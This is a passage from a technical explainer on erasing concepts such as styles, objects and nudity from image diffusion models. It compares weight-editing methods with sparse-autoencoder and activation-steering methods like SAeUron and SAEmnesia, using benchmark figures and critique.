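# Erasing concepts from image generators with sparse autoencoder features and activation steering

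## What does it mean to erase a concept without changing the model's weights?

Concept erasure stops an image generator from producing a chosen style, object, person or kind of content while leaving it able to produce everything else. Typical targets are the style of a living artist, a celebrity's face, and nudity. Generators can draw these because developers train them on enormous, mostly unfiltered collections of images from the web. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) noticed early that the task is underspecified, because someone who types the erased phrase still gets an image, and erasure alone doesn't determine what it shows. They let the person doing the erasing name a broader "anchor" concept as the replacement, so that a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh yields an ordinary painting of olive trees. Methods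 that don't specify a replacement can produce odd images.

Most erasure methods change the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. Some newer methods leave the weights unchanged and instead change the activations, the vectors that each layer computes for a token or an image patch during a run. The places where these methods can intervene depend on the generator's architecture.

### The parts of an image generator

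A text-to-image model's text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its denoiser uses these vectors to turn noise into an image step by step. The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a separate decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

To train a denoiser, developers mix a real image x₀ with random noise ε in a known proportion to get xₜ = √αₜ·x₀ + √(1−αₜ)·ε, then have the network predict ε from xₜ, the prompt and the timestep t. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used 50 such steps to collect activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 to test its method. An intervention on activations therefore acts dozens of times on a single image.

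Guidance strengthens the prompt's effect on the image. At each step, the software runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then extrapolates from the second prediction through the first: ε(empty) + s·[ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]. Here s is the guidance scale, and values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the name of an unwanted thing replaces the empty prompt, the same formula pushes the image away from that thing. This technique is called negative prompting, and it is probably the simplest form of erasure.

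In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of layers and then expands it again. It reads the prompt through cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes the arithmetic of these layers. Each image position supplies a query q, and each text vector c supplies a key k = Wₖc and a value v = Wᵥc. The match between q and k determines how much of each token's value is added to that position. Everything the U-Net receives from the text vectors passes through the matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ in each of these layers, so they are an obvious place to intervene to erase a concept.

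Newer models have no such place. A diffusion transformer (DiT) treats patches of the latent as a sequence of tokens and processes them with transformer blocks like those in language models. The original DiT took a class label instead of a prompt. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) extended it to prompts with the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), the design behind Stable Diffusion 3. MM-DiT uses separate weights for text and image tokens but joins them into one sequence for attention in every block. Information flows both ways, so the text tokens change from block to block in response to the image, whereas a U-Net's cross-attention layers all read the same fixed text vectors.

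Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 24 blocks and, for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, processes 4,096 image tokens alongside 154 or 333 text tokens (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*). FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters and two kinds of block. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes double-stream blocks, which keep text and image apart as above, and single-stream blocks, which process both with shared weights. FLUX.1 also receives one pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt and adjusts the computation inside the blocks.

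The training formula changed along with the architecture. These models use rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, (1−t)·x₀ + t·ε, and trains the network to predict the velocity along it. Sampling can take larger steps along a straight path than along a curved one. Distillation reduces the number of steps further by training a model to reach in a few steps what the original model reaches in many. Konovalova and colleagues ran the distilled FLUX.1 [schnell] for 4 steps with guidance off, and FLUX.1 [dev] for 28 steps at a guidance scale of 3.5.

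### Four places to act

A developer who wants an image generator that doesn't reproduce Van Gogh's style can remove his paintings from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this is too expensive to do on request, and it may not work. Gandikota and colleagues cited earlier findings that removing one kind of undesired content exposed another, introduced new biases, or left some of the content behind.

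A filter can inspect the finished image. The Stable Diffusion software includes a safety checker that returns a black image when it detects something unsafe. Such a filter does not give the user an acceptable alternative, and people who have the code and the weights can easily switch it off.

Weight editing lies between these two. Four such methods recur as baselines in almost every comparison:

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its prediction for the concept matches what a frozen copy predicts when guided away from the concept, as *CRCE* (2025) explains.
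- UCE (Unified Concept Editing), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, solves a least-squares problem for new Wₖ and Wᵥ, so that the erased phrase produces the keys and values of a substitute such as "art" while a list of protected phrases keeps its old ones.
- CA (Concept Ablation), from Kumari and colleagues, fine-tunes the model until its predictions for the target prompt match its predictions for the anchor prompt.
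- SalUn picks out the most relevant parameters with a saliency map and fine-tunes them to replace the target with a random other concept.

UCE takes less than a minute per concept on Stable Diffusion and CA about five minutes, but that model has under a billion parameters. Konovalova and colleagues argue that fine-tuning becomes prohibitively expensive at the size of FLUX.1, and that ESD suits distilled models badly because it relies on guidance and those models run at a fixed guidance scale. "Prohibitively" is too strong, since Li and colleagues ran ESD, UCE and CA on FLUX.1. CA reduced the rate at which a nudity detector fired from 0.359 to 0.044, while negative prompting, which needs no setup, left it at 0.364. Negative prompting worked much better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rate fell from 0.739 to 0.296.

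The fourth place to intervene is in the run, while the model generates an image. Extra code intercepts the vector that a layer has just computed, changes it, and passes it to the next layer. The weights file doesn't change, so an operator can turn the intervention on or off for each prompt, or adjust its strength, without retraining. The extra code adds a little time to every image (Cywiński and Deja put the increase at 10% for their method), and the model can still draw the concept once the code is removed.

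### A concept as a direction

To erase a concept by changing an activation, one has to know which change removes the concept and spares the rest. Researchers have adopted a working assumption from work on language models that a concept may correspond to a direction in activation space. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, 1,280 in the U-Net blocks that Cywiński and Deja chose. If activations for cartoon-style images lie further along some direction than other activations do, subtracting a multiple of that direction should remove the cartoon style. A given concept may have no such direction, or several, or one that it shares with a neighbouring concept. The evidence for the assumption is largely that interventions based on it work.

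One way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, x ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ. Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how active it is, and most of the zᵢ are zero. The training does not target any particular concept. SAeUron erases a concept by finding the features that are active when the concept is present and suppressing them.

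The other way is a difference of means. One writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", runs both, and averages the differences between the activations x⁺ (with the concept) and x⁻ (without it):

v = (1/n) · Σ (x⁺ − x⁻)

The result is a steering direction, v. To suppress the concept, the software replaces the activation x with x − αv at chosen layers, where α is the intervention strength. CASteer applies this idea to cross-attention outputs, and Konovalova and colleagues apply it to the text stream of FLUX.1.

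The two methods need very different amounts of data before they can erase a concept. Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders on activations from 81,600 prompts, but the same dictionary then works for many concepts. Konovalova and colleagues needed 20 prompt pairs for an object and 135 for nudity, but every new concept requires a new direction.

### How researchers keep score

The main benchmark for styles and objects is UnlearnCanvas. To build it, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, took stock photographs of 20 kinds of object and ran them through 60 style presets from an online photo editor. They evaluate on 50 of the styles and hold back ten. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result, so that the model can draw every object in every style, and trained classifiers to recognise both. An erasure method receives this model and one concept to remove, and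 the classifiers grade what comes out:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted with the erased concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of other concepts in the same domain that the classifier still recognises, for instance the other styles after the erasure of a style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for the other domain, here the objects.

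Zhang and colleagues obtained these scores for the four weight-editing baselines, in per cent except for FID, an image-quality measure for which lower is better:

| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 65.55 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 182.01 |
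| CA | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 | 54.21 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 61.05 |

ESD and UCE do equally well on style unlearning accuracy (UA), but UCE has lower retain scores. After UCE erases one style, the classifier recognises barely half of the objects. CA instead fails to remove much of the target.

For every method, UA counts an image as a success whenever the classifier doesn't detect the target, so even a meaningless smear passes. Zhang and colleagues examined how images were classified after an object was erased. With ESD, most were classified as "Sea" or "Trees" because they contained wave-like or leafy texture and no identifiable object. SalUn's images were spread across 11 objects and kept more of the requested style. *All but One* (2023) likewise faults ESD for mapping erased concepts to unrelated ones.

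The styles are also unusually easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues' classifier recognised 98% of the styles in images from the fine-tuned model, but only 56.7% in the same test with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real artists' styles from the WikiArt collection. Clean labels make the scores reliable, but a photo-editor preset is much more uniform than a painter's style, so success with presets may not carry over to painters' styles.

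The standard test for nudity is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts with fixed random seeds that tend to produce inappropriate images. Researchers generate an image for each prompt and run NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on the images. With a detection threshold of 0.6, Konovalova and colleagues get 612 detections from unmodified FLUX.1 [schnell]. Li and colleagues report NudeNet results as a fraction, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues object that I2P has no ground truth for what counts as safe. It also does not test the erasure of styles or ordinary objects.

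Researchers commonly measure general image quality with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) and the CLIP score. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. The CLIP score uses a model trained to match pictures with text to measure how well each image fits its prompt, so higher is better. Some papers, including Kumari and colleagues', also compute it against the erased concept's name, where lower is better. For both measures, researchers usually take captions of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. In Gandikota and colleagues' results, both measures worsened as more artists were erased. Stable Diffusion began with an FID of 14.49 and a CLIP score of 31.32; with 100 artists erased the values were 15.09 and 30.08, and with 500 erased they were 72.40 and 21.06.

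FID values mean little outside the experiment that produced them, so they should be compared only within a single paper, before and after the erasure. Li and colleagues measure 17.85 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 19.83 for unmodified FLUX.1. Both are worse than the older Stable Diffusion's 14.49, though hardly anyone would prefer the older model's pictures.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

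When a company runs the generator on its own machines, users send prompts and receive images but cannot access the code that alters the activations. They can only look for wordings that get past it. Users who download the weights and run the generator themselves can leave that code out.

Konovalova and colleagues say that SHIFT is for hosted inference and present it as a complement to weight-level unlearning. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) class SAeUron as an "external" method because removing the autoencoder restores the model's original behaviour. They consider such methods poorly suited to models with public weights. Much of the newer experimental work uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], which both have public weights.

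## How does a sparse autoencoder find a concept and suppress it?

In 2015 Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "machine unlearning", proposed rewriting a model's output as a sum of independent features. To remove something from the model, one could then block some of the terms and leave the others unchanged. Cywiński and Deja returned to this idea with SAeUron, published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, using the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the terms.

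Before SAeUron, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on an image generator distilled to draw an image in a single step, in *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. Cywiński and Deja credit them with showing that features in particular blocks are interpretable and that changing the features changes the image. Ordinary Stable Diffusion takes dozens of steps, and a block's activations can differ a lot between early steps, when the latent is mostly noise, and late ones, when the picture is nearly finished. *Revelio*, by Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), dealt with this by training a separate autoencoder for each timestep, while SAeUron uses the same autoencoder at every timestep.

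### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into an activation. Let x be the vector of 1,280 numbers that a U-Net block computes for one position in the image. In the plainest kind of SAE,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, and each row takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The entries of z are the feature values. Column i of the decoder matrix D is the direction dᵢ of feature i, so Dz is the sum Σ zᵢdᵢ from the first section. The vectors a and b are learned offsets.

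Cywiński and Deja use 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which makes 20,480. With so large a dictionary there are countless ways to rebuild any activation, and most of them mix a little of everything. The sparsity requirement rules those out. SAeUron replaces ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

They set k at 32, so 32 features out of 20,480 have to account for each position.

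A patch of plain background needs fewer features than a face does, but a fixed k gives both the same number. Training therefore uses a variant called BatchTopK, which pools a batch of B activations and keeps the B × k largest feature values in the whole pool, so some activations can keep more features than others. With batches of 4,096 activations, it keeps 131,072 values. The trained autoencoders use more features for the centre of the image and fewer for backgrounds, although the corners also get a surprising number. When the generator is running, k goes back to a fixed value.

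The loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux

The main term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. A feature that never enters the top k gets no training signal from this term, so it may stay unused for good. The auxiliary term, L_aux, is meant to bring these dead features back into use. Cywiński and Deja count a feature as dead once 10 million training samples have passed without activating it. L_aux is the error of a reconstruction that uses only the strongest dead features, which gives them a training signal. Its weight α is 1/32. One of Cywiński and Deja's two autoencoders still ended up with some dead features.

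The reconstructions are far from perfect. The two autoencoders leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

### The training data

Earlier research had found that different cross-attention blocks specialise in different aspects of an image. To find the blocks that matter most for styles and objects, Cywiński and Deja removed each block in turn, passing its input through unchanged, and looked at how the images changed. Removing up.1.2, a block in the expanding half of the U-Net, almost completely eliminated the style. Removing up.1.1 degraded objects more than removing any other block did, but they remained visible. SAeUron therefore uses one SAE on up.1.2 for styles and another on up.1.1 for objects. No single block seems to determine objects as fully as up.1.2 determines style, which may partly explain why the method does worse on objects.

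The generator is the UnlearnCanvas version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cywiński and Deja started with 80 one-sentence descriptions of each of the benchmark's 20 objects, then repeated them with "in {style} style" added for every style, which gave 81,600 training prompts. They ran each prompt for 50 denoising steps at a guidance scale of 9 and saved the activations from the two blocks. At every step a block produces a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and the SAE treats each position in the grid as a separate sample, with no record of where it came from. One image therefore yields 12,800 samples per block, and the full set about a billion. At the 16-bit precision they used, a billion samples take up about 2.7 terabytes, and they list storage among the method's drawbacks. Training the SAEs on one workstation graphics card took 28 hours for the object block and 59 for the style block.

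Much less data may be enough. In the published paper, Cywiński and Deja test training sets of 100 to 1,000 images and report good style erasure even with the smaller sets. They have also released both trained autoencoders, so anyone using the same generator can skip this stage.

They describe the training as unsupervised, which is true in that the SAE receives no labels. But the training prompts name exactly the objects and styles that the benchmark tests, though in different wording, so the SAE had ample examples from which to form a feature for each of them.

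### Ranking the features

After training, nobody knows which of the 20,480 features has to do with cats. To find out, Cywiński and Deja run a set of validation prompts, some with the concept c and some without it, and record the feature values. Let μᵢ(c) be the average value of feature i on the prompts with the concept, and μᵢ(¬c) its average on the others, both at the same timestep. The feature's score is

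scoreᵢ = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(¬c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(¬c)

with a tiny constant in each denominator to prevent division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activity on that group of prompts. Suppose that the averages of all features add up to 40 on both groups. A feature that averages 2 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. One that averages 4 everywhere scores zero, however active it is. Most features in the dictionary score close to zero for any given concept.

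Because the score averages over all the other concepts together, it can rate a feature highly even if the feature responds just as strongly to one of them. Suppose a feature averages 2 on cats, 2 on dogs and 0 on the remaining 18 objects. Its average over everything that isn't a cat is 2/19, or about 0.1, so it scores as well as the feature in the example. It can rank first for both cats and dogs.

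In the first preprint, SAeUron selects every feature whose score is above a percentile threshold. For styles, the threshold is the 99.999th percentile, which leaves one feature in a dictionary of this size. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned the threshold case by case, and it selects one, two or three features, 1.9 on average. The published version specifies the number of features directly instead of using a percentile. SAeUron ranks the features again for each timestep, so it can suppress one feature early in the run and a different one later.

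### Pushing a feature below zero

While the generator runs, the software intercepts the activations that leave the chosen block, encodes them, changes the selected features and decodes the result for the next block. It does this at every position and every timestep. The rule of Cywiński and Deja for a selected feature is

zᵢ → γ · μᵢ(c) · zᵢ, if zᵢ is greater than μᵢ(all)

where μᵢ(all) is the feature's average over the whole validation set and γ is a negative number. All other feature values stay the same. The condition works as a gate on each patch. Where the picture shows a sofa, the cat feature is at or near zero and nothing happens. Where it shows the cat, the rule applies.

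If the feature has a value of 3 at some position, its average on the concept is 2, and γ is −1, its new value is −1 × 2 × 3 = −6. Its contribution to the activation changes from 3dᵢ to −6dᵢ, so the activation moves by −9dᵢ. Setting the feature to zero would move it by only −3dᵢ. In general, the shift is (γμᵢ(c) − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ. Since each decoder column has length one, the absolute value of the coefficient of dᵢ is the distance the activation moves.

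The formula multiplies by μᵢ(c), which magnifies differences between features. Cywiński and Deja call μᵢ(c) a normalising factor, but a normaliser would even those differences out. If the concept's average were 0.1 instead of 2, the same γ would give a new value of −0.3 and a shift of −3.3dᵢ, hardly more than setting the feature to zero. This probably helps explain why a γ of −1 was enough for every style, while the values they chose for objects in the preprint range from −1 for flames to −30 for cats.

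Going below zero turns out to be essential. The published paper has a grid of results for erasing cats, dogs and towers with different multipliers and numbers of features, averaged over the three. These are the unlearning accuracies (UA), in per cent, for part of the grid:

| Features suppressed | γ = 0 | γ = −5 | γ = −10 | γ = −20 | γ = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
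| 5 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 78.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

Setting γ to zero deletes the selected features, but the generator still draws the animal or the tower more than nine times out of ten, even with 30 features deleted. Enough of the concept must reach the image by some other path. It could be in features that the ranking missed, in the fifth of the variance that the SAE doesn't capture, or in the other blocks. A strongly negative γ works against all of these, but it also gives the decoder a value far below any it received in training, which can damage the image.

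Cywiński and Deja conclude from the grid that the method is robust to both settings. This is fair for the other concepts, since in-domain and cross-domain retain accuracy (IRA and CRA) stay above 91% throughout. But UA is less steady, and at γ = −20 it falls from 95.7% with 20 features to 78.7% with 25, then rises to 97.0% with 30. Someone erasing a new object would have to search for good settings.

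### The part that the autoencoder misses

The shift of −9dᵢ in the example assumes that the activation is otherwise intact. Whether it is depends on what the software does with the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. If the software passes on the edited reconstruction by itself, every position loses about a fifth of its variance at every timestep, including positions with no trace of the concept. If it adds e back, the original reconstruction cancels out and what remains is

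x′ = x + Σ (γμᵢ(c) − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ

where the sum covers only the selected features that pass the gate. A patch with no such feature then goes through exactly as it was.

Cywiński and Deja write that they preserve the error term, but their pseudocode adds z − ẑ, the difference between the feature values before and after the edit, to the decoded activation. This cannot run as printed, because z − ẑ has 20,480 entries and the activation has 1,280. They most likely meant x − x̂. The documentation of Eval-Learn, a third-party toolkit with its own version of SAeUron, describes a correction of this kind. The high retain scores also support this reading indirectly, since it would be odd for a generator to keep drawing everything else so well after losing a fifth of the signal in one of its blocks at every step.

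The Eval-Learn toolkit also differs from the paper in where it applies the SAEs. Guidance needs two passes at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. Cywiński and Deja trained their SAEs only on the prompted pass but apply them to both, whereas Eval-Learn applies them only to the prompted pass, so the two versions may give different results.

### Do the features match the concepts?

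If the selected features track objects, their values should be enough to tell what is in a picture. Cywiński and Deja tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example based on the five most similar labelled examples. They took the feature values from the empty-prompt pass so that the classifier had to rely on the emerging image and could not pick up the prompt's wording directly. Using only the few features that the score selects, the classifier identified the object with high accuracy at most timesteps. For styles, the selected features did about as well as the entire dictionary, and accuracy rose from roughly the 30th step onwards, which suggests that style forms later than objects.

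Equally small sets of randomly chosen features also do much better than chance. This suggests that the dictionary is good, but it also means that a feature can carry information about cats without being specific to them. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the score picks out the right features.

Heat maps show more directly what the features respond to. Cywiński and Deja overlaid the feature values on the generated pictures. The features for a style called Bricks light up where the brick pattern shows, but not on the object in front of it. The butterfly features light up on the butterfly in any style. Cywiński and Deja also used GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, to identify what the highlighted regions had in common. Its output listed faces and ears for the rabbit features, and vertical flow and white foam for the waterfall features. These features correspond to parts of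 things, which matters when two animals have similar parts.

The most persuasive check runs the method in reverse, adding the selected features' directions to the activations with a positive multiplier. Given an empty prompt, the generator then produced pictures in the corresponding style. This shows that the features can cause the style as well as accompany it, although the evidence consists of example images without a score.

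### Comparison with weight editing

On UnlearnCanvas, the method's great strength is that it preserves other concepts. The table below, from the first preprint of Cywiński and Deja, gives the mean of UA, IRA and CRA in per cent. It includes two methods that the first section did not introduce: EDiff, which fine-tunes the model by solving two nested optimisation problems, and SPM, which inserts small trained adapters after the model's layers. Cywiński and Deja took the scores for all the rival methods from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark paper rather than rerunning them.

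| Method | Style mean | Object mean | FID | GPU memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 97.85 | 83.69 | 61.43 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| ESD | 91.17 | 64.05 | 65.55 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| SalUn | 90.57 | 94.28 | 61.05 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
| EDiff | 88.42 | 76.39 | 81.42 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| CA | 83.18 | 72.92 | 54.21 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| SPM | 79.22 | 81.23 | 59.79 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| UCE | 68.78 | 56.11 | 182.01 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

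For styles, SAeUron scores 96.76 on unlearning accuracy (UA), 98.70 on in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) and 98.10 on cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA). ESD removes the target style slightly more often but loses nearly a fifth of the other styles. For objects, SAeUron scores 84.23, 90.05 and 76.78 on the same measures, and SalUn scores higher on all three.

The published version has different results for objects. It reports how often the classifier recognises each of the 20 objects after each one is erased, and these figures average to a UA of 78.8% and an IRA of 95.5%. This is weaker erasure than in the preprint, but better preservation of the other objects. SalUn scores higher on average than either version's results. Even with a perfect CRA, the published results would have a mean of 91.4%, against SalUn's 94.3%.

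The reported slowdown in image generation also changed, from 10% in the preprint to 1.92% in the published paper. Each SAE has about 52 million parameters and works for every concept in its domain, while most of the weight-editing methods need a new copy of the generator for each concept.

SAeUron erases some objects much better than others, which the averages don't show. After erasure, the classifier finds no dogs, frogs, jellyfish or sandwiches, but it still recognises humans in 91.4% of the images that should not contain them, statues in 73.0%, trees in 67.2%, butterflies in 53.4% and towers in 50.0%. Cywiński and Deja attribute the failure on humans to the complexity of the class. A concept may also be spread over more features than the score selects. *SAEmnesia* calls this feature splitting and tries to prevent it by training the autoencoder with labels.

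Some erasures take other animals with them:

| Erased object | Share of images in which the classifier still recognises other objects |
|---|---|
| Cats | dogs 0.0%, rabbits 3.0% |
| Dogs | cats 4.2%, birds 73.2%, rabbits 92.8% |
| Rabbits | cats 0.0%, fish 12.6%, frogs 51.0%, dogs 99.2% |
| Fish | rabbits 4.6%, frogs 10.6% |
| Frogs | fish 48.8%, rabbits 54.6% |

The benchmark score makes this damage look modest. With cats erased, a generator that draws no recognisable dogs and hardly any rabbits still has an IRA of 87.5%, because the other 17 objects are mostly fine.

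With an autoencoder, unlike with fine-tuning, one can look up what went wrong. Cywiński and Deja traced the trouble with cats and dogs to feature 17,704, which is active on the heads of both animals. When either animal is being erased, the score selects this feature during the first ten of the 100 timesteps, then picks features that barely respond to the other animal. Suppressing the shared feature in those ten steps, when the composition of the image takes shape, is apparently enough to ruin both. The score misses the overlap because it compares a concept only with the average of everything else, and one could reduce the problem by also comparing the concept with its nearest neighbours. However, similar heads hardly explain why erasing fish also removes rabbits.

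Weight-editing methods also confuse similar objects. SAeUron has no anchor concept, so after an erasure the image often contains no identifiable object and the classifier's guess is close to random.

### Several styles at once, and styles the autoencoder never saw

A company that hosts an image generator will usually have more than one erasure request. Following the benchmark's protocol, Cywiński and Deja erased six styles in sequence (Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh). After each step, they measured UA over all the styles erased so far and the average of the two retain scores. SAeUron kept both measures high, while the rival methods got worse and worse at drawing other things.

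Fine-tuning to remove a second style starts from a model that the first round has already altered, so the damage accumulates. SAeUron instead adds one feature per style to a list of features to suppress, so removing six styles affects only six of 20,480 features at any timestep. Six styles is still few compared with the hundreds of artists on whom Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE. A longer list would be more likely to include features that also contribute to styles the model should keep.

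Everything so far concerns concepts that were in the SAE's training data. To see what happens with others, Cywiński and Deja trained a new SAE on a random half of the benchmark's styles and then used it to erase all of them:

| Styles | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the SAE's training data | 99.76 | 99.23 | 98.48 |
| Not in the training data | 51.00 | 67.38 | 98.36 |

The preprint also gives a CRA of 80.74% for the two halves together. That figure must be wrong, because an average can't be lower than both of its parts. With an unseen style, the erasure fails about half the time and also removes a third of the other styles. Evidently, the best available feature for an unseen style is one that several styles share. The objects in the pictures are almost unaffected.

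Cywiński and Deja present this as a sign that SAEs generalise, and 51% is far better than nothing, but these results are not good enough for a provider to act on a request. The provider would have to collect activations for the new style and retrain the autoencoder, which removes much of the appeal of one dictionary for all concepts. The test also gives some idea of how much the headline scores depend on training on the benchmark's own list of styles.

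SAeUron suppresses nudity well but is much less effective on broader concepts. In the published version, the modified generator produced no nudity on 143 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce it, and prompts optimised to defeat SAeUron rarely succeeded. On the whole I2P set, which also covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, shocking images and illegal activity, SAeUron has almost no effect. A classifier called Q16 labels 46.9% of the unmodified model's images inappropriate, compared with 44.6% with SAeUron, 33.5% with UCE and 31.1% with ESD. For hate and harassment, the share is slightly higher with SAeUron than with no intervention.

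Cywiński and Deja's explanation is that their SAEs learn features for things one can point to in a picture, such as a cat's ears or whiskers. Blood and bare skin fit that description, but harassment is a relation between the people in the picture, and a feature that describes one position on a 16 × 16 grid is unlikely to capture it.

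## Does training the autoencoder on labelled concepts make erasure cleaner?

SAeUron trains its sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, so the SAE won't necessarily represent flowers with a single feature. It might split the concept across several, a problem known as feature splitting, with one feature responding to petals and another to stems, or one active early in image generation and another later. Suppressing only one of these features leaves the others to produce flowers in the image, but suppressing all of them is more likely to affect features that also represent other concepts.

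*SAEmnesia*, which a group at the University of Turin presented at ICML in 2026, uses flowers as its example. Without labels, the best feature for flowers gets only 0.0166 on the score that SAeUron uses to rank features, and many others score nearly as much. After training with labels, feature 11,979 scores 0.0404, far above the rest. In heat maps for rabbits, the best feature from the unlabelled SAE covers only part of the animal, and its coverage is inconsistent from one timestep to the next. In an extreme case, SAeUron has to suppress 205 features to erase nudity.

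Besides splitting, several concepts can share a feature, as cats and dogs share feature 17,704. Labels could help with both problems, but a training method that fixes one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

### One feature for each concept

SAEmnesia starts with an SAE trained in the usual way. It assigns each of the benchmark's 20 objects and 50 styles to its highest-scoring feature, then continues training with labels. The labels come from the prompts, so nobody has to annotate images. If the prompt is for a cat in Cartoon style, every activation from that image gets the labels "cat" and "Cartoon", including those from the background.

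The new loss is

L = L_SAE + β·(L_CA + η·L_DC) + λ·L_L1

L_SAE is the ordinary SAE loss. The concept assignment loss, L_CA, is the average of −log σ(v) over the concepts present, where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On a picture of flowers, the loss is 0.69 if the flower feature has a value of 0 and 0.05 if it has a value of 3, so training makes the feature more active on flowers.

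L_CA does not make the flower feature less active on other pictures, so the other two terms have to do that. L_L1 penalises large feature values in general, and L_DC penalises correlation between the features assigned to objects and those assigned to styles. The weights have to be chosen carefully, because with β at 10 instead of 3, the generator produced completely white images.

The *SAEmnesia* experiments also suggest that it helps to label what the generator should keep as well as what it should erase. With labels for objects only, erasing objects gave an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 95.75% but a cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) of just 75.09%. Labelling the styles as well raised CRA to 86.46% but lowered UA to 90.90%. Adding L_DC raised CRA by only about two more points.

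To erase a concept, SAEmnesia applies SAeUron's rule to the one feature assigned to that concept. For SAeUron, the Turin group counts seven intervention strengths and up to 30 features, or 210 combinations to search per concept. Fixing the number of features at one leaves only the seven strengths, which accounts for the reported 96.67% saving in the search for settings. The saving is real, but one could also shrink SAeUron's search by using a coarser grid. The labelled training is more than five times slower than ordinary SAE training in the group's own timings.

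The chosen multipliers (γ) are also smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 instead of −21.25. The activations can still shift as much, because the rule multiplies γ by the feature's average activity on the concept, which the labelled training increases.

L_DC compares objects with styles but not with other objects, so it does nothing to separate cats from dogs. In the main version of SAEmnesia, the two animals still share the same top feature at ten timesteps, as many as in SAeUron. A version trained with labels from the start reduced this to three.

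### Reserving features in advance

Guided sparse autoencoders (G-SAE) come from research on language models. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve a small block of features for the labelled concepts before training begins, instead of assigning each concept to whichever feature already fits it best. They train the reserved features with binary cross-entropy:

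L_BCE = −y·log σ(v) − (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(v))

Here y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The left-hand term is the same as in SAEmnesia's L_CA. The right-hand term penalizes the feature for being active when the concept is absent, which L_CA does not do. Adding a multiple of the feature's decoder column to the activation steers the model. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* tests this on toxicity, writing style and private attributes in text, and reports finer control with less loss of quality than earlier methods.

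Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adapted G-SAE to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, and as far as they know, they were the first to do so. Where the concept's feature exceeds its average, their method shifts the activation by a fixed amount along that feature's decoder column. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct.

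### Separating patterns of features

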